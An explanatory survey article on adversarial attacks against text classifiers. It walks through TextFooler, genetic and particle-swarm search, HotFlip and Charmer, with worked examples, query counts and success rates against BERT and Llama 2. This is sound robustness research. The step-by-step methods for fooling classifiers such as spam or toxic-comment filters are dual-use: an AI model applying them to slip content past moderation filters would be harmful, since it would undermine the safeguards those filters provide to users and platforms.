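# How adversarial text attacks compare: whole-text generation, learning across examples, and the size of the change

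## What is an adversarial text attack, and in what three ways do attacks differ?

An adversarial text attack alters a text so that a classifier mislabels it, while a human reader would still give it the original label. The classifier can be any model that sorts texts into categories, such as a spam filter, a toxic comment detector or a model that marks film reviews as positive or negative. The research began with images, when Szegedy and colleagues found that small changes to pixels could fool an image classifier with high probability without affecting human judgement. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models*, credit Jia and Liang with the first such attack on neural networks for text, in 2017. Most researchers who build these attacks want to measure a classifier's robustness or find difficult examples to retrain it on, while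 a spammer wants to get messages past a filter.

The classifier under attack is called the victim model. An adversarial example is an altered text that the victim misclassifies even though the true label is unchanged. Changing a single character can be enough. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The victim was a classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model that is still a common test victim. It judged with 92% confidence that the second sentence followed from the first. When the attack replaced the final full stop with the letter "g", turning the last word into "peopleg", the classifier switched to "neutral" with 58% confidence.

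### The task stated formally

Write f for the victim, x for the original text and y for its correct label. The attack starts only from texts with f(x) = y, since a text that the victim already gets wrong needs no attack. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, then look for a text x′ that meets four conditions at once:

f(x′) ≠ y, Pert(x, x′) ≤ ρ, Sim(x, x′) ≥ τ, Q ≤ B

Pert is the share of words that differ between the two texts. Sim is a similarity score that a separate model computes. Q is the number of queries, each of which submits one text to the victim and receives one answer. The experimenter sets the limits ρ, τ and B. The attack here is untargeted because any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label t, so that f(x′) = t. With only two classes, the two goals are the same.

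Researchers don't agree on the constraints, and looser ones make the same attack look stronger. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, put no limit on the share of changed words. They reject an altered text if an inference model rates the probability that it contradicts the original at 0.2 or more, if its similarity score is below 0.8, or if a language model rates it as more likely than not to be unacceptable English. They also require its length to be within 30 characters of the original's.

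The formula omits the most important condition, which is that the true label of x′ is still y. Only a person who reads x′ can confirm this, and the formula uses thresholds on Pert and Sim as a substitute for that judgment. A text can therefore pass all four tests and still not be an adversarial example, because its meaning has changed and the victim's new label is correct.

The notation also assumes a fixed list of labels. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes two settings where this assumption fails: classifiers that may attach several labels to one text, and large language models that sometimes answer with a label outside the list, such as "Happy" where the list has "Joy". "Happy" counts as a successful attack under a literal reading of the definition, though few people would call it one.

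### Why text is harder than images

Pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can change an image too slightly for anyone to see. The fast gradient sign method, an early image attack, does this in one step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L). L is the loss, a number that grows as the victim's output gets worse. Its gradient, ∇L, gives the direction to move each pixel to increase the loss. The attacker picks ε small enough to keep the change invisible.

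Text can't be changed by a small ε, because there is nothing halfway between "good" and "goof". The smallest possible change is one character, and a reader can usually see it. Zhang and colleagues add that small changes to text easily alter its meaning: deleting one "not" can reverse the sentiment of a review, whereas changing individual pixels doesn't turn a cat into another animal.

Attackers can partly avoid this problem by working on word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which neural networks represent words. They can push an embedding along the gradient, but the result usually lies between words, so they must replace it with the nearest real word, which may fit badly. The alternative is to search among real words, but a sentence of 20 words with ten candidate replacements for each has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰. In *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, Wong (2017) instead trained a text generator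 by reinforcement learning, citing the difficulty of applying image methods to text.

### What the attacker can observe

An attacker with white-box access has the victim's parameters and can compute gradients. Soft-label access provides only the class probabilities for each submitted text, and hard-label access only the predicted class. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) calls the corresponding attacks gradient-based, score-based and decision-based, and adds blind attacks, which use no information from the victim.

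An attack is much harder when the attacker sees only the victim's predicted label, not its probabilities. Suppose an edit lowers the victim's confidence in "positive" from 0.98 to 0.71. An attacker with soft-label access sees progress and keeps the edit, but one with hard-label access sees "positive" both times, so the edit looks useless.

The definition of "black-box" varies. Roth and colleagues note that their 2024 attack, which needs only the victim model's confidence, is grey-box under one definition and black-box under another. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) calls the same kind of access grey-box. The terms soft-label and hard-label avoid this ambiguity.

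### How attacks are scored

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an accepted adversarial example. Post-attack accuracy is the share of texts that the victim still classifies correctly after the attack. Suppose a victim classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attack succeeds on 720 of those 900. The success rate is 80%, and post-attack accuracy is 180 out of 1,000, or 18%, because the 100 texts that the victim misclassified before the attack are still counted. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes this convention. A paper that leaves out those 100 texts would report a post-attack accuracy of 20% for the same attack.

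A third figure, the relative fall in accuracy, is easy to misread. In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) attacked a convolutional network (a type of classifier older than BERT) that labelled film reviews, and lowered its accuracy from 89.95% to 18.5%. They divide this fall of 71.45 percentage points by the starting accuracy and report a dip of 79.43%. In the example of 1,000 texts, the same calculation gives (90 − 18)/90 = 80%, so the relative fall matches the attack success rate as long as the attack changes only texts that the victim first classified correctly.

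Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Roth and colleagues have their model write 48 candidates for each text and count a success if any of them passes, and they acknowledge that more candidates raise the rate. Efficiency is usually measured as the average number of queries per attacked text. For an attack that needs training, this average can leave out most of the queries. The RL-ATTACK figures, for example, include the queries made during the attack but not those used to train the attacker.

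Other measures describe the altered text:

- The share of words changed suits attacks that swap words in place. The OASIS formula compares the first word with the first, the second with the second and so on, so one word inserted at the front can make the whole sentence count as changed.
- Embedding similarity comes from a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with 1 for vectors that point the same way.
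- Perplexity stands in for fluency. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word), so predictable text scores low.
- Validity is the share of claimed adversarial examples to which human judges still give the original label.

Vijayaraghavan and Roy measured something close to validity by showing each of 100 successful adversarial examples to three workers, and 94.6% of the workers' labels matched the original labels. Roth and colleagues warn against comparing such rates between papers, because the rates vary with the instructions, the strictness of the judges and the dataset. Some benchmarks combine several measures into one score. For example, BeamAttack's evaluation uses the BODEGA score, which combines success with a semantic similarity score and Levenshtein distance (the smallest number of single-character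 edits that turns one text into the other).

### Three tools that attacks use

A masked language model such as BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. An attacker can hide "wonderful" in "the acting is wonderful" and use the model's top predictions as candidate replacements. These predictions fit the context but may change the meaning, as "terrible" would here.

An encoder-decoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns the input text into vectors, and the decoder produces an output text one token at a time, using those vectors and the tokens it has already produced. Translation systems often have this design, and so do many paraphrase models, which restate a sentence in other words.

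Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores for the outputs it tries. The policy π is a probability distribution over possible actions, such as which word to write next, and the reward r is a number that rates the result, such as the drop in the victim's confidence in the correct label. Policy-gradient methods sample an output x′, compute its reward, and move the attacker's parameters in the direction r · ∇log π(x′|x), which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The gradient passes only through the attacker, so soft-label access to the victim is enough.

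### Three separate questions

**Does the attack edit the text or write a new one?** An editing attack changes parts of the original text and keeps the rest. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes such attacks by four components: a goal, a set of allowed changes, a set of constraints and a search method. In end-to-end generation, one model takes the original and writes the complete altered text, without separate steps for choosing and replacing words.

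**Does the attack learn across texts?** A search-based attack tries edits on one text, guided by the victim model's outputs, and carries nothing over to the next. A learned attack has parameters trained on many texts to cause errors in a victim model, so that it works on texts it has not seen. A paraphrase model is not a learned attack unless it has also been trained to cause such errors.

The two questions give four combinations, and each has a working example.

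| | Not learned | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Edits the original** | TextFooler, which swaps influential words for near-synonyms | RL-ATTACK, a masked language model trained to propose harmful replacements |
| **Writes a whole text** | A paraphrase model as it comes, the baseline of Roth and colleagues (2024) | The same paraphrase model after training against the victim |

An attack can use reinforcement learning and still be search-based rather than learned (the right-hand column). The soft-label attack of Zang and colleagues, for example, applies reinforcement learning to one sentence at a time. For a sentence of m words, the policy starts by giving each word a probability of 1/m of being chosen for replacement, and the victim's scores then shift those probabilities until the attack succeeds. The attack is search-based because these probabilities can't be reused for the next sentence. Zang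 and colleagues also built a version for hard-label access, which is learned because its parameters, first trained against a stand-in victim, carry over to new sentences.

**What size of unit does the attack change?** This is its granularity. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) distinguishes four levels: character, word, phrase and sentence. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) describes phrase-level attacks as replacing several consecutive words, and multi-level attacks as combining the levels. An invented film review, which a reader would label positive in every version, shows the difference:

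| Level | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful and I left smiling. |
| Character | The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderfvl and I left smiling. |
| Word | The plot is thin, but the acting is marvellous and I left smiling. |
| Phrase | The plot is thin, but the cast does a superb job and I left smiling. |
| Sentence | I walked out with a grin, because the actors are terrific even if the story doesn't amount to much. |

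A multi-level attack might write "marvellous" and misspell "smiling" in the same sentence. Surveys don't always classify attacks the same way. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) lists TextBugger, an attack from 2018, as word-level, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* (Alsmadi, 2021) lists it as character-level, and the OASIS paper describes it as combining both.

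Whole-text generation and sentence-level change are separate properties, and an attack can have either without the other. The trained paraphraser of Roth and colleagues turned "Elsewhere, the tendency is towards more developed packaging than before" into "Elsewhere the trend is toward more developed packaging than before", which changed the victim model's label from neutral to positive. The paraphraser generated every word of the output, but changed only a comma, a synonym and a letter. The encoder-decoder of Vijayaraghavan and Roy also generates its whole text, and its pretraining included word- and character-level changes, such as "film is gud" for "movie was good". An edit can also be sentence-level, as when an attack keeps every original word and adds a distracting sentence.

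### Two ambiguous terms

"End-to-end" can mean that one model writes the whole text in one pass, or that gradients run through the entire system during training, from the victim's loss back to the attacker's parameters. Discrete words normally block those gradients, because picking the most probable word has no useful gradient. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2020) solves this with the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the picked word with a weighted blend of all word embeddings. Its "end to end solution" fits both senses, and training it requires white-box access to the victim. The paraphraser of Roth and colleagues fits only the first sense, because it writes whole sentences but receives no gradient from the victim.

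"Generalisation" covers at least three claims. An attack may work on new texts from the same dataset against the same victim. The RL-ATTACK experiments on inference test this by training on one split and reporting results on another. An attack may also work against a victim other than the one it was made for, which is called transfer. Or it may work on a new dataset, where topics, text lengths and labels can all differ. Roth and colleagues use the word more loosely still when they move from sentiment to question types, since they train new attackers for the new task and only the method carries over.

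OASIS changes the victim and the dataset at the same time. It uses 100 film-review sentences and a BERT victim to choose a sequence of three attacks from a pool of seven existing ones. It then applies that sequence unchanged to news articles and other texts, and to victims that include the large language model Qwen2.5. Only the sequence carries over, and each attack still starts its search from scratch on every text.

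## How does an attack find its changes by editing one piece at a time?

A search-based attack repeats a short cycle: it makes a small change, checks that the new text is still acceptable, submits it to the victim, and uses the output to decide what to change next. The four components of an editing attack determine how this cycle runs. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, one of the best-known attacks of this kind, whose four components are as follows.

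| Component | What it decides | In TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | When the attack has succeeded | The victim's label is no longer the correct one |
| Transformation | Which changes the attack may try | Swap one word for one of its 50 nearest neighbours in a word embedding |
| Constraints | Which altered texts it discards | Same part of speech, word similarity of at least 0.7, sentence similarity above a threshold |
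| Search method | Which changes it tries first and which it keeps | Rank the words by influence, then replace them one at a time |

The transformation and the constraints together define the search space, the set of texts that the attack could produce. The search method only decides how the attack explores that space. The TextAttack library stores 24 published attacks as combinations of these components, so a user can replace one and keep the rest. For instance, changing the goal lets a word-swapping attack work on a translation system instead of a classifier. In their 2021 survey, Roth and colleagues observe that many published attacks differ in a single component. Researchers still use TextAttack's components. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* applied the library's transformations and a greedy search to exam-style questions for large language models, changing the instructions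 and the question but never the answer options.

### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler needs soft-label access. It first deletes each word in turn and submits the shortened text to the victim. The importance of a word w is the resulting fall in the probability of the correct label y:

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

If deleting w changes the victim's label to z, the attack also adds the rise in the probability of z, F_z(x without w) − F_z(x), to w's score. Words whose deletion changes the label therefore rank first. The attack then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to make the text ungrammatical.

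Next, TextFooler takes the most important word and collects up to 50 candidate replacements from an embedding adjusted to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. (Other attacks get their candidates from a thesaurus, a masked language model or a list of typing errors.) TextFooler discards candidates with a different part of speech, puts each remaining one into the sentence, and uses a sentence encoder to check that the meaning has not changed too much. It then queries the victim model with only the candidates that pass.

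If any candidates flip the label, the attack picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the victim's confidence most, if any do, and moves to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without flipping the label.

### A ten-word example

Take the invented review "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful throughout", and suppose that the victim rates it positive with probability 0.94. That takes one query. Ten more queries, one for each deleted word, give these made-up results:

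| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| acting | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| but | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| throughout | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| plot | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| the, is, the, is | 0.94 each | 0.00 |
| thin | 0.97 | −0.03 |

Deleting "wonderful" flips the label, so its score is the 0.53 fall in "positive" plus the 0.53 rise in "negative", or 1.06. Five of the ten words are stop words, so half of the deletion queries tested words that the attack will never change.

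Suppose four replacements for "wonderful" pass the filters. The victim model's probability for the original label is 0.91 with "superb", 0.88 with "marvellous", 0.83 with "terrific" and 0.66 with "wondrous". None flips the label, so the attack keeps "wondrous", which lowers the probability most, and moves on to "acting". Three replacements for that word pass the filters, and the probability is 0.61 with "performance", 0.47 with "performing" and 0.38 with "playing". The last two flip the label. The attack chooses "performing" because the sentence encoder places it closer to the original, even though "playing" lowers the probability further.

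The result is "The plot is thin but the performing is wondrous throughout", which is clumsy but still a positive review. The attack took 1 + 10 + 4 + 3 = 18 queries. The filters use no queries, since the attacker runs them on its own machine. Without them, testing 50 candidates for each of the two words would have taken 100 queries.

In the 2019 experiments, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on MR, a dataset of film reviews averaging 20 words, from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words and made 166 queries per review on average. On IMDB reviews, which average 215 words, it lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing only 6.1% of the words, with 1,134 queries per review. Removing the sentence-similarity check lowered accuracy on MR further, to 6.2%, but made the replacements worse. For example, the full attack changed "very expressive" to "very affective", while the attack without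 the check changed it to "very diction".

### Other ways to search

TextFooler visits each word once and never goes back. In the example, it fixed "wondrous" in place before it reached "acting", and another pair of words might have worked better. Full greedy search tries all allowed replacements at all positions in every round and keeps the best change. Beam search does the same but keeps the b best texts from each round, so a change that ranks second at first can still turn out best later. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a text of W words with T candidates per word, the number of queries grows as W·T for ranked search, W²·T for greedy search and b·W²·T for beam search.

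Genetic search keeps a whole population of altered texts. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built the first well-known version, which works like this:

1. Make 60 copies of the text and change one word in each. The attack picks the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. It takes the eight nearest neighbours, uses a language model to keep the four that fit the context best, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.
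2. Submit all 60 texts to the victim and stop if the best of them gets the wrong label.
3. Otherwise, carry that best text over unchanged and breed 59 new ones. Each child has two parents, with stronger texts more likely to be chosen, and takes each of its words from one parent or the other at random. Then change one more word in the child.
4. Go back to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

Breeding can combine two partly successful edits, so if one text contains "wondrous" and another "performing", their child may contain both. Against an LSTM, a type of network that processes text word by word and predates BERT, the attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews and changed 14.7% of the words. A greedy version that used the same word-changing step without a population succeeded on 52%. On the inference dataset SNLI, the attack with breeding succeeded on 70%. There it could change only the second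 sentence of each pair, which was about nine words long.

Particle swarm search also keeps a population, but its members copy from the best texts found so far instead of breeding. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack with 60 "particles", each of which is one version of the sentence. The search records the best version each particle has been and the best version any particle has found. Each word position in a particle has a number, called its velocity, that sets the chance of copying the word at that position from one of these two versions. Early on, particles are more likely to move towards their own best version, and later towards the shared one. Random word changes keep the search from settling too soon. Their probability is max(0, 1 − 2E/D), where E is the number of words already changed and D is the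 length of the sentence, so they stop once half the words differ from the original.

Local search works on a single text but can undo or revise earlier replacements. In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), each step replaces an original word, restores one, or exchanges one replacement for another. The attack takes whichever step helps most and stops when none helps. With only the first kind of step, this is ordinary greedy search, which had lower success rates in the paper's tests.

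They also prove a modest guarantee, which assumes that replacements have diminishing returns, meaning that each adds less the more words the attack has already changed. Under that assumption, if some word has more than two candidates, local search reaches at least half of the best possible score, where the score is one minus the probability of the correct label. If the best possible score is 0.9, the guarantee is 0.45, which is too low to flip a victim with two classes. Text does not always have diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues give a case in which one replacement raises the wrong label's probability more after another replacement than before it, and the bound is weaker in such cases.

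All of these methods rely on the victim's probabilities, but *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) presents an attack that needs only the predicted label. It swaps in random synonyms until the label flips, restores as many original words as it can, and then improves the remaining substitutions by genetic search.

### Does the search method matter?

New attacks often introduce a new search method and a new search space together, so a higher success rate is weak evidence that either one is an improvement. Yoo and colleagues give the example of TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues compared with the genetic attack even though the two filter their candidates differently. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly for the same reason.

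Yoo and colleagues therefore kept the search space fixed and varied only the search method. The table shows some of their results for BERT on the short film reviews. In the strict space, a replacement must have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word in a synonym embedding. In the wider space, replacements come from HowNet, a database that breaks words down into units of meaning. Both spaces also require the same part of speech and a high BERTScore, a measure of similarity between whole texts. Query counts are averages per successful attack.

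| Search method | Strict space: success | Queries | Wider space: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 17.6% | 12 | 48.8% | 49 |
| Ranking by deletion | 17.0% | 29 | 53.6% | 59 |
| Greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam, b = 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 81.2% | 632 |
| Genetic | 21.8% | 516 | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 2,413 | 82.4% | 2,039 |

The choice of search space matters more here than the choice of search method. The worst method in the wider space does more than twice as well as the best one in the strict space. Population methods also seem to gain little from their extra queries. Across the whole benchmark, excluding one outlier, particle swarm used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search for a success rate 1.2% higher. The genetic attack needed more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 settings and beat it in one. Yoo and colleagues recommend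 beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked search for anything longer.

The first row seems to contradict Jin and colleagues, who found that ranking was essential, but they held the share of changed words fixed. Their random version could not make up for bad choices by changing more words, as it could in the benchmark. In their test, BERT's accuracy on the same dataset stayed at 68.3% after the attack with random choice, compared with 11.5% with ranking. Ranking seems to help mostly by keeping the number of changes down, and careful search reduces it further. On long restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, in the wider space, beam search changed 2.4% of the words in BERT's inputs, deletion ranking 5.1% and random order 7.5%.

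In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) asked whether attacks needed to search at all. They first adapted a method from image attacks to text, estimating a gradient by sampling nearby words. It barely improved on existing methods, so they tried some deliberately crude ones. One goes through the words in random order and swaps in random allowed replacements. Another always picks the allowed replacement farthest from the original word. A third samples replacements at random, going over the text repeatedly until the label flips or it runs out of attempts.

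With the strict constraints, the farthest-word rule succeeded on 12.3% of the film reviews, using about 5 queries per review. Particle swarm had the highest success rate, 22.0%, but used about 2,456 queries. Repeated random sampling reached 17.3% with 15 queries, slightly ahead of deletion ranking at 17.0% with 30. Unlike the other methods, random sampling could change the same word more than once, which gave it an advantage.

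Berger and colleagues then removed all the constraints. The established search methods and repeated random sampling both succeeded on practically every review. Random sampling reached a 98.7% success rate with 16 queries, while greedy search needed over 1,100.

They attribute both results to the benchmark, concluding that its constraints are too strict and its victims too easy to break for it to distinguish good search from bad. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, the average word in the embedding has 0.72 permitted neighbours, and words that have any neighbours average 2.63, so even a clever search has almost nothing to choose between. Without constraints, a search has many options, but the victim is so brittle that almost any of them will work.

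The argument is convincing for the two settings tested, but not for everything in between. In the wider search space of Yoo and colleagues, with the same kind of victim and the same reviews, success ranged from 48.8% to 82.4% depending on the search. This is probably because BERTScore judges the whole text, so an attack that changes unimportant words first uses up the amount of change it is allowed. Success rates also make random sampling look better than it is. Without constraints, it changed 37.5% of the words in a film review, while greedy search changed 9.2%. A review with more than a third of its words replaced at random may well have lost its original meaning.

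Other studies have not settled the matter. Liu and colleagues published in the same month as Berger and colleagues, so their study is not a reply. They put local search into five existing attacks, kept each attack's own candidate words, and tested 26 victim models. Local search usually matched or beat the success rate of population methods with about a tenth of the queries, and it succeeded much more often than simple heuristics. This suggests that the search method matters when there are enough candidates to choose from. *TextHacker* (2022) found the same on a smaller scale for hard-label access, where local search did better than random substitution. *PivotAttack* (2026) included the language models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3 among its victims, but its baselines are other hard-label attacks. Nobody seems to have tested Berger and colleagues' argument by rerunning their crude rules on victims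 that are hard to break.

### An evolutionary attack from June 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) returns to genetic search with an attack called GAversary. It stores each candidate as a list of changes, such as "word 2 becomes 'apples'", rather than as full text. Each candidate in the first population has up to five changes. A child keeps each of its parents' changes with probability one half.

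GAversary's main novelty is how it picks new words. It hides a randomly chosen word, estimates what would fit the gap from up to four words on either side, and takes the words nearest to that estimate in an embedding as candidates. It then inserts the candidate that moves the victim model furthest towards an error. Alzantot and colleagues instead looked for candidates among the neighbours of the original word.

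Singh and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, and compared the results with two ranked-search attacks, BAE and A2T. These are the figures for BERT on the short film reviews, where its accuracy before the attack was 84.2%:

| Attack | Post-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

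BERT held up better on news articles, where its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 73.2% under GAversary and to 81.6% under BAE. The convolutional network did worst on the film reviews, where its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 5.8%.

These gains can't be attributed to evolution, because the search method and the search space changed together. GAversary has no part-of-speech or similarity constraint, while BAE checks sentence similarity and A2T checks both. Yoo and colleagues had warned against this kind of comparison six years earlier. The loose constraints also allow substitutions that change the meaning, such as "some of the figures from the real-life story" becoming "some of the numerals". One example replaces "the" with "per", although the method is supposed to leave stop words alone. The population size is also unclear, because the text gives 60 and the parameter table gives 20.

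The baselines did not include TextFooler. In 2019, TextFooler had reduced BERT's accuracy on the same dataset further while changing fewer words, though it used somewhat more queries. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think the newer attack is stronger.

### What this approach can't do

Starting afresh on every text wastes queries. In the worked example, the attacker used 18 queries and found that the victim underrates "wondrous". The next review may also contain "wonderful", but the attack will again delete each word, rank the words and try "superb". With a better search method, each run needs fewer queries or succeeds more often, but it still starts afresh.

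The other limit comes from the transformations. Word swaps keep the number and order of the words, and even attacks that insert, delete or merge words work on one spot at a time. Roth and colleagues say that attacks of this type don't change the rough syntactic structure of the document. For example, no single word swap turns "The acting impressed everyone" into "Everyone admired the acting". Swapping one word at a time would produce texts such as "Everyone acting impressed everyone" along the way, which any reasonable grammar or similarity check would reject, so the attack would have to make all the changes at once.

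The four components allow that, because a transformation can be any procedure that turns one text into another. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020) uses a sequence-to-sequence model, which generates one text from another, for the mutation step of a genetic search. The search still starts over for each text, but it no longer has to build new versions from fixed word swaps.

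## What changes when an attack alters characters, words, phrases or several levels at once?

Greedy search and beam search work on letters, words and phrases, but the size of the unit affects the victim model's input and what a reader notices. Readers can easily spot a typo and still understand the word, while a badly chosen synonym can look normal and change the meaning of the sentence.

### Characters

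BERT and most later language models process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters. Common words each have their own token, while rarer words are split into several. "Wonderful" has its own token, which appeared in many favourable sentences in BERT's training data. A reader can easily recognise "wonderfvl" as the same word, but it has no token of its own, so the tokenizer might split it into "wonder", "f", "v" and "l". That sequence appeared rarely, if ever, in the victim model's training data, and it carries little of the original praise.

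*HotFlip* (2017) introduced a quick way to find damaging typos for an older kind of victim that processes text letter by letter. The attack needs white-box access. It represents each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per letter of the alphabet, where the entry for the letter present is 1 and all the others are 0. Changing letter a to letter b subtracts 1 from entry a and adds 1 to entry b. If J is the victim's loss and x_ij is the vector for letter j of word i, the estimated rise in the loss is

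∂J/∂x_ij(b) − ∂J/∂x_ij(a)

Suppose the gradient at the "u" of "wonderful" is −0.2 for "u", 0.1 for "a" and 0.5 for "v". Changing "u" to "a" should raise the loss by 0.3, and changing it to "v" should raise it by 0.7. As *White-to-Black* (2019) explains, the attack gets these estimates from one forward and one backward pass through the victim model. A text of 60 letters has 60 × 25 = 1,500 possible swaps, and testing each one separately would take 1,500 forward passes.

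HotFlip's estimate assumes the loss changes linearly, but swapping a letter is a large step, so the real change can be quite different. HotFlip uses beam search to find several flips that work well together. It treats inserting a letter as a series of flips, since each later letter in the word moves by one place. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), a survey, notes that HotFlip finds few adversarial examples under strict constraints with only one or two flips. HotFlip can also swap whole words.

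Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, point out that HotFlip can use gradients to rank letters only when the victim is a character-level model. With BERT, the gradient reaches the tokens but not the letters inside them. DeepWordBug (2018) avoids this problem by using only the victim's outputs. It ranks the words by importance and puts a random typo into the top ones, such as two swapped neighbouring letters or a missing letter.

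### Charmer and the case for character attacks

Many researchers came to see character attacks as weak, because they can't easily use gradients and because spelling correctors seem to stop them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues built an attack called Charmer to challenge this view. It needs soft-label access and keeps the Levenshtein distance from the original text small.

Charmer treats every letter, and every gap before, between or after letters, as a position that it can change. "Hello" has five letters and six gaps, so it has 11 positions. Filling a gap inserts a character, emptying a letter's position deletes it, and overwriting a letter replaces it. A sentence of 106 characters has 213 positions, which is about the average in SST-2, a film-review dataset. With an alphabet of 60 characters, that gives up to 213 × 61 = 12,993 single edits and roughly 169 million pairs of edits. Charmer cuts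 this down as follows:

1. Put a space at each position in turn, or remove the space if there is already one there, and submit each version to the victim. This takes 213 queries in the example.
2. Keep the 20 positions where the loss was highest, and try every character of the alphabet, as well as deletion, at each of them. This takes another 20 × 61 = 1,220 queries.
3. Keep the single edit with the highest loss. Stop if the label is now wrong. Otherwise, test all the positions again, because the first edit may have changed which ones matter.

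The attack makes at most 10 edits, or 20 on longer news texts. Its loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, so the victim model is about to change its label when the loss reaches zero. A faster version tries only one position in step 2.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with older attacks at their default settings. They attacked models including BERT and Llama 2-Chat 7B, a large language model from 2023. To use Llama 2 as a classifier, they placed each sentence between instructions and compared the probabilities of the possible labels as the next token. They used the fast version of Charmer on Llama 2. The table gives their results on SST-2. TextBugger mixes character and word edits, and BERT-ATTACK takes replacement words from a masked language model.

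| Attack | Level | Success on BERT | Character edits | Success on Llama 2 | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Character | 81.4% | 3.7 | 50.8% | 5.2 |
| TextBugger | Character and word | 68.5% | 6.0 | 41.9% | 9.0 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Word | 69.6% | 12.2 | 57.9% | 12.1 |
| TextFooler | Word | 95.2% | 17.2 | 85.8% | 20.9 |
| Charmer | Character | 100% | 1.5 | 95.5% | 2.6 |

Charmer succeeded on every review that BERT had classified correctly, averaging about 1.5 character edits. On news articles, Charmer succeeded on 98.5% with 3.7 edits, while DeepWordBug succeeded on 60.5% with 11.8. This gap suggests that the older DeepWordBug did badly because it chose its typos at random, rather than because typos are a weak kind of change. A 2019 attack that repeatedly searched for the best character change had already reached 90.9% on SST-2 in the same test, though on the news articles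 it took more than five times as long as Charmer. The Llama 2 result can't be assumed to hold for current models.

A small edit distance does not guarantee that the text keeps its meaning. Changing "now" to "not" takes one edit, and nothing in Charmer's search forbids it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran the attack under five restrictions meant to keep each word recognisable. It could not change a word's first or last letter, alter the same word twice, touch words of fewer than four letters, or use anything except lowercase English letters. It still fooled BERT on 96.7% of the reviews, with 1.9 edits on average. (The restrictions make much more difference when a spelling corrector checks the text first.)

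Similarity scores may understate how close a text with typos is to the original. DeepWordBug's misspelled reviews scored 0.80, while TextFooler's reviews scored 0.82 even though TextFooler changed more than four times as many characters. The sentence encoder that computes the score is also a neural network, so misspellings can disrupt it as they disrupt the model under attack.

### Words

A word swap usually leaves the victim model with familiar tokens. It works because a classifier can attach very different weights to words that a reader finds interchangeable. The main choice is where the replacements come from. Embeddings and thesauri supply words that are related to the original but may not fit the sentence, while a masked language model supplies words that fit the sentence but may be unrelated to the original.

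BERT-ATTACK (2020) uses BERT, a masked language model, to attack models built on BERT. It searches much as TextFooler does, but measures a word's importance by masking the word instead of deleting it. BERT's suggested replacements can include antonyms, as can those from an ordinary embedding, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts.

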